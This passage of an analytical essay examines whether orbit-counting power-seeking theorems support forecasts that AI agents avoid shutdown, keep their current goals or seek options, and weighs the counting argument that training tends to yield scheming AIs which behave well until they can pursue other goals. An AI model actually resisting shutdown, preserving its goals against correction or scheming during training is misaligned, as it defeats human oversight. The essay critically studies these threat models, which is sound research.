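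$$\frac{a+b}{2}>\frac{3a+b+c}{5}\quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad b-c>\frac{a-c}{3}$$

So the veto is better when the middle outcome lies more than a third of the way up from the worst to the best. If the utilities are independent and uniform, the middle outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so the veto is better with probability 2/3. With the heavy-tailed distribution used above, the best outcome is usually far above the other two, and the probability falls to 2 − √3, or about 0.27.

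Both priors are exchangeable and even make utilities independent, but one favours the veto and the other favours the boost, because the priors weight the orbits differently.

The orbit count therefore assumes less than a uniform prior over all goals would. A uniform prior needs a limited range of rewards, because no uniform probability distribution covers all the real numbers. It also needs a scale on which to spread the rewards evenly. The count needs neither, nor does it require a judgment about whether an agent is more likely to have one overriding goal or several of similar importance. But using the count to work out how probable a choice is does require assuming that, once the list of rewards is settled, every state is equally likely to receive the highest.

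### A prior that treats candy differently

Suppose the rewards in the original candy example are still independent, but candy's is uniform between 0 and 2 while the other two remain uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time, candy is worth more than 1 and is always best. The other half, its reward is uniform between 0 and 1 like the others, so it is best a third of the time. Candy is therefore best with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and waiting is best with probability only 1/3.

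This prior isn't exchangeable, because swapping candy and chocolate would give chocolate the wider range. As with the developer who was 90 per cent sure of candy, the other two permuted versions favour waiting. Waiting has probability 5/6 when either chocolate or the hug has the wider range. The average of 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 must be 2/3, because choosing one of the three priors at random produces an exchangeable prior.

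The versions that give 5/6 also show that a prior can favour waiting without being exchangeable. Waiting is at least as probable as candy if each goal favouring candy is no more probable than the goal produced by swapping candy with chocolate. No two goals become the same goal after the swap, so the total probability of the swapped goals is at least that of the goals favouring candy. A reader who rejects exchangeability can therefore still use the pairing, but has to compare the probabilities within each pair.

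### One-element orbits in the 2021 paper

Lemma B.3 in Turner and colleagues' appendix already gives part of the equivalence. It covers any distribution over reward functions that is the only member of its orbit. If one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" distributions, the inequality holds for at least half of each orbit, so it must hold for every distribution that is alone in its orbit.

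Turner and colleagues single out IID rewards as an example. But a distribution has a one-element orbit exactly when every permutation leaves it unchanged, which is what it means for a prior to be exchangeable. The lemma therefore also covers the prior with one randomly chosen rewarded state. (Certainty that candy is the rewarded state is a different distribution, and its orbit has a member for each state that could take candy's place.)

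Lemma B.3 goes from the orbit result to exchangeable priors. It compares two probabilities but doesn't give their values, so in the candy example it shows only that waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as candy. Getting the figure of 2/3 requires the share in each orbit. Going from exchangeable priors back to the orbit result relies on the fact that a uniform distribution over one orbit is itself exchangeable.

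The lemma can also refute claims about "most" goals. Turner and colleagues apply it to the environment where going north is a detour. If going north were at least as likely to be optimal as going north-east for most distributions, it would also have to be at least as likely under independent uniform rewards. A single calculation shows that it isn't, so the claim is false, even though the northern position has at least as much POWER for most distributions.

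### Shah and Turner on whether the theorems concern probabilities

Rohin Shah and Turner, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, discussed this question in the comments on a post in which Turner extended the theorems beyond Markov decision processes. In one of the post's examples, an agent watches a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image for 50 time steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies" and can no longer influence what it sees. Any other first move leaves 10^196 possible histories open. For every utility function over histories, at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 permuted versions therefore rate flipping the second pixel at least as highly as dying.

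Turner illustrated this number by imagining that someone chooses an atom in the universe and then makes a second pick uniformly at random from all the atoms. He wrote that the two picks are about 10^117 times more likely to be the same atom than a utility function is to favour dying. A commenter asked whether this assumed a uniform distribution over utility functions.

Shah replied that the theorems typically state that for every reward function there are N others that seek power or avoid dying, and that they "aren't themselves talking about probability distributions". He agreed that the comparison with atoms only makes sense given a uniform distribution, and that anyone who wanted a probabilistic reading would use one. Turner answered that the results are "not centrally about the uniform distribution". He said the central result was the one about orbits, and that he had mentioned the uniform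 case, which was more of a consequence, to highlight how strong the effect is.

Shah is right about the theorems as stated, because pairing goals involves no probabilities. He is also right that the atom comparison needs a distribution, but that distribution only has to be uniform within each orbit, not over all utility functions. So under any exchangeable prior, the probability of a strict preference for dying is at most 1 in (10^196 + 1).

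Turner is right that the uniform case follows from the orbit result and that the reverse doesn't hold. In Tarsney's example, independent uniform utilities favour the veto with probability 2/3, although some whole orbits favour the boost, so a result for that one prior doesn't establish that every orbit agrees. But for a single orbit, the connection is closer than "consequence" suggests, because the count and the probability under a uniform distribution are the same number. One can't accept the count as a forecast while rejecting the probability.

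The extreme figures also depend most on exchangeability. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a million chance that the designers gave the agent a specific utility function that favours dying, and otherwise has an exchangeable prior. Dying then has a probability of at least one in a million, about 10^190 times the bound from the orbit count.

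## Change what is permuted and count again

An orbit count needs a list of outcomes to permute, and we can usually draw up that list in more than one way. In the candy example, we could list candy as one outcome or list each flavour separately. The share of goals that favour waiting depends on which list we use. Readers can test any such count by describing the same situation differently and counting again.

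### Splitting an outcome

Suppose candy comes in k flavours, and the agent stays forever with the flavour it picks. If each flavour has its own reward, there are k + 2 outcomes. When all the rewards differ, each outcome has the highest reward in an equal share of the orbit. Two of the outcomes require waiting, so under average reward the share that favours waiting is

$$\frac{2}{2+k}$$

The share is 2/3 with one flavour, 1/2 with two and 1/5 with eight. Splitting chocolate or the hug raises it again. By splitting outcomes on both sides, we can get any fraction between 0 and 1.

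Now suppose the agent cares about candy but not its flavour, so all flavours must have the same reward. Then there are only three rewards to permute, and the share returns to 2/3 no matter how many flavours there are.

With eight flavours, the figures of 1/5 and 2/3 come from incompatible priors. The first requires a prior that is exchangeable over all ten outcomes, and the second requires one under which the flavours always have equal rewards. If a prior met both conditions, any two of the ten outcomes would always have equal rewards, because permuting the outcomes doesn't change the prior, and the agent would have no preferences. So anyone who uses one figure as a probability has to reject the prior behind the other.

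It also matters whether the agent can choose the flavour. Suppose a machine hands out one of two flavours at random. Taking candy is then worth the average of two rewards, while waiting is worth the higher of the other two. If the four rewards are 10, 9, 2 and 1, candy is better in a sixth of the orbit. If they are 10, 3, 2 and 1, it is better in half. The proof from copies doesn't apply here, because no relabelling turns a gamble between two outcomes into a certain outcome. Turner accepted a similar correction when he extended the theorems beyond Markov decision processes, after a commenter pointed out that if one action leads to gambles over three histories and another to gambles over two, no permutation can turn one kind into the other.

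### Does the agent's design settle the number of states?

Turner replied to the worry about splitting in a post that he published as *MDPs are not subjective* and also as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Critics had said that a single state in one of his diagrams could equally well be a million states that look alike to us. Turner asked why the state in Pac-Man in which a ghost has caught the player couldn't be 5 googolplex different states. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) He answered that we can't imagine whatever states we like. Engineers give a system a set of actions and some encoding of its surroundings, such as camera images or game screens, and these determine which states are distinct, together with the rules of the game. Positing 5 googolplex game-over states therefore means claiming that a reward function could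 assign them different rewards, which is false for Pac-Man. Turner granted that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make the player die at once.

This deals with people who split states only for the sake of argument, but engineers choose the encoding, and small changes to it can matter. In Turner's version of Pac-Man, the game-over screen shows the final position, so deaths in different positions end in different terminal states. If the screen went blank instead, every death would end in the same state. Many of the outcomes that now count in favour of staying alive would disappear, although the player's moves would be the same.

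One commenter objected that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the interface between agent and environment, and suggested a Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival and death then lead to one outcome each, so the count is even. Turner replied that he didn't claim there was one correct encoding. To predict what agents will do, he would consider the environment and the encodings engineers might use, and for each encoding choose a distribution over the reward functions we expect to assign.

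That is a sensible way to make a forecast, but it includes a prior over goals. The encoding determines which reward functions are possible, and hence which permutations we could count, but it doesn't show that the members of an orbit are equally likely.

### Dreamland

Thorstad applies the splitting idea to shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' environment, the agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem of Turner and colleagues then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room, for most distributions over reward functions and at every discount rate.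 The dream states could stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep, so the reasoning used to conclude that most agents would avoid shutdown would also imply that most would choose to count sheep in this modified environment.

Three dream states are enough to copy either room, one to enter by and two to rest in, if the agent can also stay put in any dream state. A larger Dreamland gives a larger majority. The rooms have four states in which the agent can spend time in the long run, so with d dream states, at least d/(d + 4) of any orbit with distinct rewards favours dreaming under average reward. With 96 dream states, that is at least 96 per cent.

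Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, or they can deny it.

Thorstad argues that if they accept it, the threat they have identified isn't durable, because designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. One reply is that the count doesn't show that this remedy would work. If an agent's highest reward is in the right-hand room, it will go there however many dream states we add. But if an orbit count can't show that agents will enter Dreamland, it also can't show that they will avoid shutdown.

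Someone who accepts the count would do better to reply with Tarsney's argument for survival, which relies on containment instead of counting. If the agent could count sheep in either room, under average reward it would lose nothing by staying out of Dreamland, however many dream states we added. Thorstad's environment doesn't allow this, since the dream states exist only inside Dreamland. Whether a real system would face Thorstad's choice depends on whether it could do the same harmless things without giving up its other options.

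The other response is to deny that most agents would enter Dreamland, because a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this view but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a hundred dream states makes little difference to the agent, we can't conclude much from shutdown having been a single state.

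*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper, contains the same dilemma. It also includes the claim that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, "we will lose access to most of Turner and colleagues' results". The 2026 version drops this claim. It was too strong, because we can put all the dream states into one group, give the group a single reward, and permute rewards among groups. Shutdown or dreaming is then one outcome again, and a version of the theorem still applies.

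But we have to treat the rooms in the same way. If the agent doesn't care where in a room it ends up, there are three outcomes: left, right and off. If it cares only whether it is on or off, there are two, and the count is even. To conclude that most goals favour staying on, we need a reason to think goals distinguish more finely between ways of being on than between ways of being off. That seems likely for many tasks. A delivery robot's goal would distinguish between the addresses where it might leave a parcel, but probably not between dreams. But this is a claim about the goals people give robots, and we can't derive it from a diagram of states.

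### Three counts for the same four pixels

Turner's example of a pixel-flipping agent shows how much the choice of outcomes can change a count. The small version has only four pixels, but the agent still has 50 time steps and "dies" if it flips the first pixel on its first move. The bounds below are for the share of any orbit in which flipping the second pixel is at least as good as dying.

| What the agent's goal is about | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Bound for surviving |
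|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The history of observations | 1 | 4^49 | 4^49/(4^49 + 1) |
| The history of actions and observations | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1/2 |

For goals about states, Turner supposes that the agent sees the time step and whether it is alive, and that it stays in its final state forever, so only that state affects its average reward. A dead agent has one possible final state, and Turner gives a surviving agent 16, one for each pattern of four black or white pixels. Swapping the dead state's reward with each living state's reward gives 16 separate pairings, which leads to the figure of 16/17.

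Turner's figure of 16 is too high if the agent must flip a pixel at every step. Each flip switches the number of black pixels between odd and even, so after a fixed number of steps the agent can reach only 8 of the 16 patterns. The bound is then 8/9. The agent can reach all 16 only if it can leave the image unchanged for a step. The figures for histories don't have this problem, because they count sequences of flips.

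A goal about observation histories assigns a utility to the whole sequence of images. Death leaves only one possible sequence. A surviving agent has 49 more moves with four choices each, which gives 4^49 sequences, or about 3 × 10^29. We can swap the utility of the dead sequence with that of any of these, so survival is at least as good in all but about one in 3 × 10^29 members of any orbit. The count now also seems decisive against a partial loss of control. If some first move left the agent able to flip only two pixels, it would have 2^49 sequences left. The full set contains 2^49 separate copies of that smaller set, so the bound for keeping full control would be 2^49/(2^49 + 1).

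If goals can also depend on actions, survival no longer has an advantage. A dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step, although nothing changes on the screen, so it too has 4^49 possible histories. We can match these one to one with the survivor's histories and swap the utilities in each pair. The swap turns every goal that favours survival into one that favours death, and vice versa. Every orbit therefore contains equal numbers of goals that favour death and goals that favour survival.

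For example, the swap turns the goal of ending with an all-white image while still alive into the goal of making certain choices after they have stopped having any effect. This is a valid utility function over actions and observations, but not over observations alone. A commenter asked Turner how the tendency could disappear when many goals in the larger set don't depend on actions. Those goals still favour what they favoured before, but their orbits now include many goals that do depend on actions, and the count gives every goal in an orbit the same weight.

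Goals about states can run into the same difficulty. Ofer, a commenter on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, imagined a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the possible futures form a tree. We can add a similar record to the candy example by having the agent with candy write one of two words in a notebook while the waiting agent chooses between chocolate and the hug. Each side now has two final outcomes, and the share that favours waiting falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

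Ofer argued that adding a record of past actions shouldn't make instrumental convergence disappear if the record affects nothing else. He also said that a detailed description of the world may already contain such a record. If physical processes are deterministic and reversible, the present state usually reveals which actions led to it.

Turner agreed that the tendency disappears for most goals defined over the enlarged states. But he pointed out that a uniform distribution over rewards for the original states doesn't stay uniform when we carry it over to the enlarged ones, because all of its reward functions ignore the log, and that it still gives the same predictions about shutdown. He also distinguished an action log from a security camera, which can't record the choices of an agent that no longer exists. Ofer replied that we could instead imagine a robot shut in a box, where it can move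 but can't affect anything outside.

They agree that the two counts differ, and they agree on why. To choose between the counts, we need to know whether an agent's goals are likely to depend on the log. Turner said that the goals we might want to give an agent are "generally very structured", and that we should therefore still expect instrumental convergence in practice. That is a reason to prefer the original description, but it depends on a judgment about goals.

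### Permuting features instead of states

Designers usually reward a few features, such as points scored or resources collected, rather than choosing a separate reward for every state. Turner later adapted the theorems to this case by permuting the weights on features instead of the rewards of states.

In one of his gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares, the agent starts in the middle and can go left or right. It can stop at either of two states on the left or any of three on the right. If every state has its own reward, the right side contains one copy of the left, so the theorem guarantees that going right is at least as good for half of any orbit. (Counting directly gives 3/5 when all rewards differ, because a third state isn't enough for a second copy.)

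Now let reward depend only on the shape the agent is standing on. The left side has a triangle, the right side has a circle and a star, and each side also has one state with no shape, where the reward is 0. We can swap the triangle's weight with the circle's or the star's. Either swap turns the left side's options into part of the right side's, because it doesn't affect the states with no shape. With two copies, the guaranteed share rises to 2/3.

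As before, the guarantee includes ties. If all three weights are negative, the agent's best option is to stand where there is no shape. It can do that on either side, so every member of the orbit is a tie.

According to Turner, a symmetry between states carries over to features when permuting the states and then reading the feature gives the same result as reading the feature and then permuting its values. For example, moving the triangle state onto the circle state and then reading its shape gives "circle", and so does reading its shape first and then swapping the names of the two shapes. In such cases, the usual theorem applies to the features.

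The condition fails in another of Turner's gridworlds, where reward depends on the agent's coordinates. The agent starts at (0, 0), and its reward is

$$R(x,y)=\alpha_1 x+\alpha_2 y$$

On the left it can stop at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and on the right at (1, 0) or (1, 1). There are only two weights, so the only permutation that changes anything swaps α₁ and α₂. Swapping them can't turn a negative coordinate into a positive one, so neither side contains a copy of the other.

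If both weights are −1, the best reward on the left is 2 and the best on the right is −1. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so the whole orbit favours going left. If both weights are 1, the whole orbit favours going right. There is therefore no majority result in either direction.

We can get an even count by changing the rules. If every state has its own reward, there are two places to stop on each side, so the count is even. It is also even if we keep the coordinates but allow reversing the signs of both weights, since this turns every goal that favours one side into one that favours the other.

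Permuting features instead of individual states can also weaken a result. Turner notes that if the only two features are being alive and being dead, the counts for survival and death are equal, although permuting individual states might give a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival.

### What to state before quoting a count

Anyone who quotes an orbit count should first say what the outcomes are. "Most goals avoid shutdown" could refer to final states, histories of observations or weights on features. In the pixel example, the bound for survival ranges from an even split to near certainty, depending on which is used.

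They should also say which group of permutations they used. A group is a set of rearrangements that we can combine or undo without leaving the set. Turner and colleagues use all permutations of the states, but smaller groups are possible. In the original candy example, these are the lowest shares of any orbit for which waiting is optimal:

| Permitted rearrangements, besides leaving the rewards alone | Lowest share for waiting |
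|---|---|
| All permutations of the three outcomes | 2/3 |
| Rotating the three rewards | 2/3 |
| Swapping candy and chocolate | 1/2 |
| Swapping chocolate and the hug | 0 |

The last row is 0 because candy stays the favourite when the other two rewards change places. The equivalence between counts and priors holds for every row because its proof works for any finite group. A guaranteed share of 2/3 under rotations means waiting has a probability of at least 2/3 under every prior that rotations leave unchanged. This is more general than the result for exchangeable priors, because a prior can be unchanged by rotations without being unchanged by swaps.

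Finally, they should explain why they chose these outcomes and this group. Someone who cites 16/17 for the pixels might say that the reward depends only on the final state, that the agent can reach all 16 images, and that we have no reason to expect a higher reward for one final state than for another. We can check the first two points by looking at the system's design. The third needs either evidence about where the agent's goals come from or the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish.

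## Ask whether equal weights can be defended

Turner and colleagues rely on the principle of indifference when they write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. If we apply the principle to the members of an orbit, we can use the count as a forecast. This defence doesn't require us to know where an agent's goals come from, because our ignorance justifies the equal weights.

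Other passages in their paper fit this reading. They introduce the distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", and they note that independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, form the maximum-entropy distribution, which is roughly the one that assumes least within that range. They also say that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the reward function. That is true of the theorems, but a forecast based on the count does depend on that uncertainty.

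### Three answers about one chord

The standard objection to the principle is that it can give several answers to one question. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

| What we treat as uniform | When the chord is longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's distance from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
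| The two points where the chord meets the circle | With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other end lies on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint in the disc | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that we can choose between these answers by looking at what the question leaves out. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size, its exact position or the direction we view it from. We have the same information in versions of the problem that differ only in these respects, so Jaynes required us to assign the same probabilities in each.

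The viewing direction makes no difference to the answer. Changing the size of the circle rules out uniform endpoints, because that assumption can hold for at most one size. The remaining distributions give a long chord a chance of $2^{-q}$ for some positive number q, with q = 1 for the first row of the table and q = 2 for the third. Shifting the circle slightly then forces q to be 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses agreed with the predicted distribution of chord lengths.

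Jaynes thought the prediction worked because the people tossing the straws had so little control. Having no reason to prefer one event over another, he wrote, "is not enough to make them occur equally often". Any other distribution would have to give different results on slightly displaced circles, and someone who can barely hit the circle can't aim precisely enough to produce that difference, though a precise machine could produce any distribution we liked.

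Drory (2015) argues that the symmetries lead to different mathematical requirements depending on how we imagine someone selecting the chord, and that each of Bertrand's three answers satisfies them under some procedure. If he is right, the symmetries don't pick out one answer, and we still need to know something about the procedure.

### Which symmetries does our evidence have?

Jaynes's rule seems well suited to orbits. Suppose we know only that an agent will reach one of three outcomes, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Renumbering them would leave us with the same information, so our probabilities should stay the same, which makes our prior exchangeable. Because the list is finite, we don't have to spread probability over a continuous quantity. But we still have to choose the list, and splitting candy into flavours would change the count.

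But in the candy example we know, besides the numbers, that the agent can have candy at once and must wait for chocolate or the hug. Swapping chocolate and the hug leaves this description unchanged, but swapping candy and chocolate doesn't, because chocolate would then be the outcome available at once. If we allow only the first swap, the guaranteed share for waiting drops to 0.

The same thing happens whenever one first move offers strictly more options than another. A true symmetry of the environment that keeps the starting state fixed can only match first moves that offer equally many options, so it can't match a smaller set of options with part of a larger one. The copies that Turner and colleagues call environmental symmetries are enough for their theorem, but they don't show that our evidence is symmetric between the two sets.

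To get an exchangeable prior, we also have to assume that the layout of the environment gives us no information about the goal. For example, learning that candy is the outcome available immediately must not change the probability that candy is the favourite. That would be reasonable if a random number generator had filled in the rewards, because its output doesn't depend on which state gets which reward. It is less reasonable if someone chose the rewards with the environment in view, or if the agent acquired its goal by acting there.

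Indifference is especially hard to defend for shutdown, because the people who build a system know which state it is. They might give it no reward because they want the system to work, or they might train the system to accept it. These choices would change the probability in opposite directions, so the failure of indifference doesn't by itself show whether the orbit count is too high or too low.

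### Counting addition tables

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against indifference using a case where we can check the forecast. They target an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

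Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. The network sees the answers to 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those answers perfectly is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

The share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If training were like drawing one at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. But networks trained on this task generalise to new problems in practice.

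We can turn this into an orbit count by taking the correct table of sums and permuting the answers to the unseen problems. Two randomly chosen problems have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of having the same sum, so the average member of this orbit gets about one unseen problem in 15,000 right. Nearly all permutations of the correct table are therefore useless for addition, but it would be wrong to infer from this that a trained network will be useless too.

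Networks can represent the bad functions, but standard training usually avoids them. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks while explicitly rewarding poor performance on held-out data. These networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and they usually lay close to the good networks in the space of possible parameters.

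Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid in general. They say it seems to work for coins and dice only because people make them to behave that way. If we applied it to a die's final orientation instead of its six faces, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners.

Belrose and Pope also consider a restricted principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that directed everything it did, this principle might allow equal weights on goals but not on behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, and they regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. Their example is a hospital system that generates many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice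 suit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would pick something the classifier scores well, like cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits.

Carlsmith replied that goals do explain some behaviour robustly. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and can see that the flight will take him. This dispute matters for the orbit theorems whatever the weights, because Turner and colleagues assume an agent that acts optimally for a reward function. If no reward function explains what a system does, their count doesn't apply to it.

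### How much weight does ignorance justify?

Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument to a strict count. He argues that a model could end up scheming in "lots of ways", so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training won't select a schemer. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope object that he is still applying the principle of indifference, and to an ill-defined set of ways.

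In his reply to their post, Carlsmith compared the problem to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks that if we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give a "hefty" probability to a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but it isn't clear that we should change our minds much about his dinner. Carlsmith says that, similarly, it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how training behaved, and the fact that it didn't happen doesn't settle the question of scheming.

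He also asked what should replace indifference in ordinary cases. In his example, one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer. A probability near 1 in 1,000 that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass seems sensible, even though nobody built the town to work like a fair die. This is a good answer to the claim that equal weights suit only gambling equipment.

The restaurant example also shows how little precision this kind of reasoning supports. Weighting restaurants equally gives a Chinese dinner a probability of 1,000/1,101, or about 91 per cent, while weighting cuisines equally gives it a third. "Hefty" could describe either number. Carlsmith's reply therefore makes it harder to dismiss a possibility just because the support for it comes from a count, but it doesn't justify using 2/3 or 99/100 as the probability that an agent will keep its options open.

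Carlsmith accepts that evidence about training could quickly outweigh a count. But he wants critics to name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. For example, a preference for simple functions might explain why networks don't overfit, but it might still favour schemers.

In a later comment on the post, written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Steven Byrnes said that a proper count, of programs instead of functions, doesn't predict overfitting. A simple rule uses few of the available bits and the rest can take any values, so a great many programs implement it. He also said that passing a test is not the same kind of evidence against scheming as it is against overfitting, because an overfitted network gives wrong answers on new problems, while a schemer gives right answers on purpose.

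Another commenter asked what counting adds once we have to weight each possibility. We can infer that our lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though most numbers between 0 and 1 are far from 0.6. A third participant granted that we always need some weighting, but said the real claim was that AIs would care about something other than human values under every reasonable weighting.

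That would be a stronger claim than one based on a single uniform prior, but it needs an argument about which priors are reasonable. The orbit theorems provide such an argument only for exchangeable priors. In a May 2026 forum exchange, a writer who accepted counts as some evidence argued that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce legs, yet it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces them. We don't know how hard it is to do the same for harmless goals, and we can't find out by counting DNA sequences or goals.

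### Gallow states the prior first

Gallow avoids part of this dispute by laying out the prior before drawing any conclusions. He grants for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, we should treat an AI's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He sets aside the worry that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. He then assigns a number to each possible world, meaning a complete way things could turn out, to represent how well that world satisfies the AI's desires. The prior over these numbers must meet three conditions:

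1. The expected satisfaction is the same in every world. Call it μ.
2. For each world, satisfaction is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short by that amount.
3. Learning how well some worlds satisfy the AI tells us nothing about the others.

These conditions don't make the prior exchangeable, because satisfaction may vary more in one world than in another. For most of his results, Gallow also assumes that different actions lead to different worlds, so that an agent can care about its actions as well as their consequences.

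He states in Proposition 3 that, for any two courses of action with different expected consequences, the AI is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because each set of desires can be paired with its reflection about the average, μ, so that a world valued 3 above μ becomes a world valued 3 below it. The original and the reflection are equally likely under the prior, and the reflection reverses every preference between two courses of action. The result holds however many resources or future choices one course of action includes.

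This is consistent with the 2/3 probability of waiting, because waiting covers two complete plans, one ending in chocolate and the other in a hug. Candy is as likely to beat each plan as to lose to it, but it has to beat both to be chosen. By Proposition 5, in a choice between n actions, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being chosen. With three plans, each has a probability of at least 1/4, so the probability of waiting is between 1/2 and 3/4. If all three outcomes have the same distribution, the prior is exchangeable and the probability of waiting is again 2/3.

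Proposition 4 adds the assumption that satisfaction follows the same normal distribution in every world. The AI is then more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probabilities of the worlds an action might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. An action with a certain result scores 1, while a fair coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71. Averaging two independent values pulls the result towards the mean, μ, so a gamble is less likely to be the best action (or the worst). The effect is modest. If one action has a certain result and two others each depend on a separate coin toss, the certain one is best with probability 0.37 and each of the others with probability 0.32.

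Gallow finds two more biases with the same structure as the candy example. One is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent that changes its desires will certainly choose a, while an agent that keeps them can choose a or b. Gallow shows that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. With identical distributions the probability is again 2/3, because two of the three possible results involve keeping them.

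The other bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent sees a new prize each day and must either take it and end the game or wait. If there are 100 prizes, only one plan involves taking the first, so an agent with normally distributed desires waits on the first day with probability 0.99. An orbit count gives the same figure.

But the option that leaves an agent more choices isn't always the one that helps it survive. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play. Gallow concludes that random desires do make some choices more likely than others, but that this gives at best weak support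 for expecting a catastrophe. He also stresses that "more likely" needn't mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

### When some outcomes are more alike

Readers of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to two parts of this argument. One pointed out that Proposition 3 compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence is usually about first steps. If an agent has a million moves to make, two particular sequences may be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all the best sequences begin by improving technology. Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions. More plans may begin with a step that opens up further choices, but those plans may leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

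The other objection concerns independence. Several commenters expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly, and one suggested a prior in which the rewards of similar worlds are correlated. Suppose the rewards for candy, chocolate and the hug are normally distributed with the same average and spread. If they are independent, waiting is best with probability 2/3. If chocolate and the hug have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with candy, the probability falls to 0.55, because having both available is little better than having one. With 99 outcomes after waiting, all correlated in this way, the probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.72.

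Proposition 3 still holds after this change, because reflecting correlated normal values about their average leaves the prior unchanged. Proposition 5 may fail, because if an agent always values one outcome exactly halfway between two others, that outcome is never the unique favourite, yet the proposition would give it a probability of at least 1/4.

Exchangeable priors allow correlation, so this objection is weaker against the orbit count than against Gallow's model. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, the probability for waiting is still 2/3. But under an exchangeable prior, chocolate's value can't be more correlated with the hug's than with candy's. In a realistic environment, some states will be nearly identical and others very different, so the objection applies to the orbit count too.

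Gallow defended his prior as the most natural one he could find. He said he was trying to be charitable to people who claim that an AI's desires will probably lead it to seek power, and he asked critics what other distribution those people had in mind. That is a fair question for anyone who makes this claim about random goals. One commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one produced by the training procedures people actually use.

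### Belief, summary or starting point

Equal weighting needs little defence as a way of summarising an orbit. Saying that two thirds of these reward functions favour waiting is like saying that two thirds of the towns in a county have a railway station, which can be true even if nearly everyone lives in a town without one.

To adopt equal weights as a belief about a particular agent, we need a reason to think that whatever produced its goal didn't distinguish between the states. Belrose and Pope show how badly such a belief can fail when the process does distinguish. But we can reject equal weights without knowing what the process favours. So their estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance or less of emerging spontaneously has to rest on their separate claims about which networks training tends to produce.

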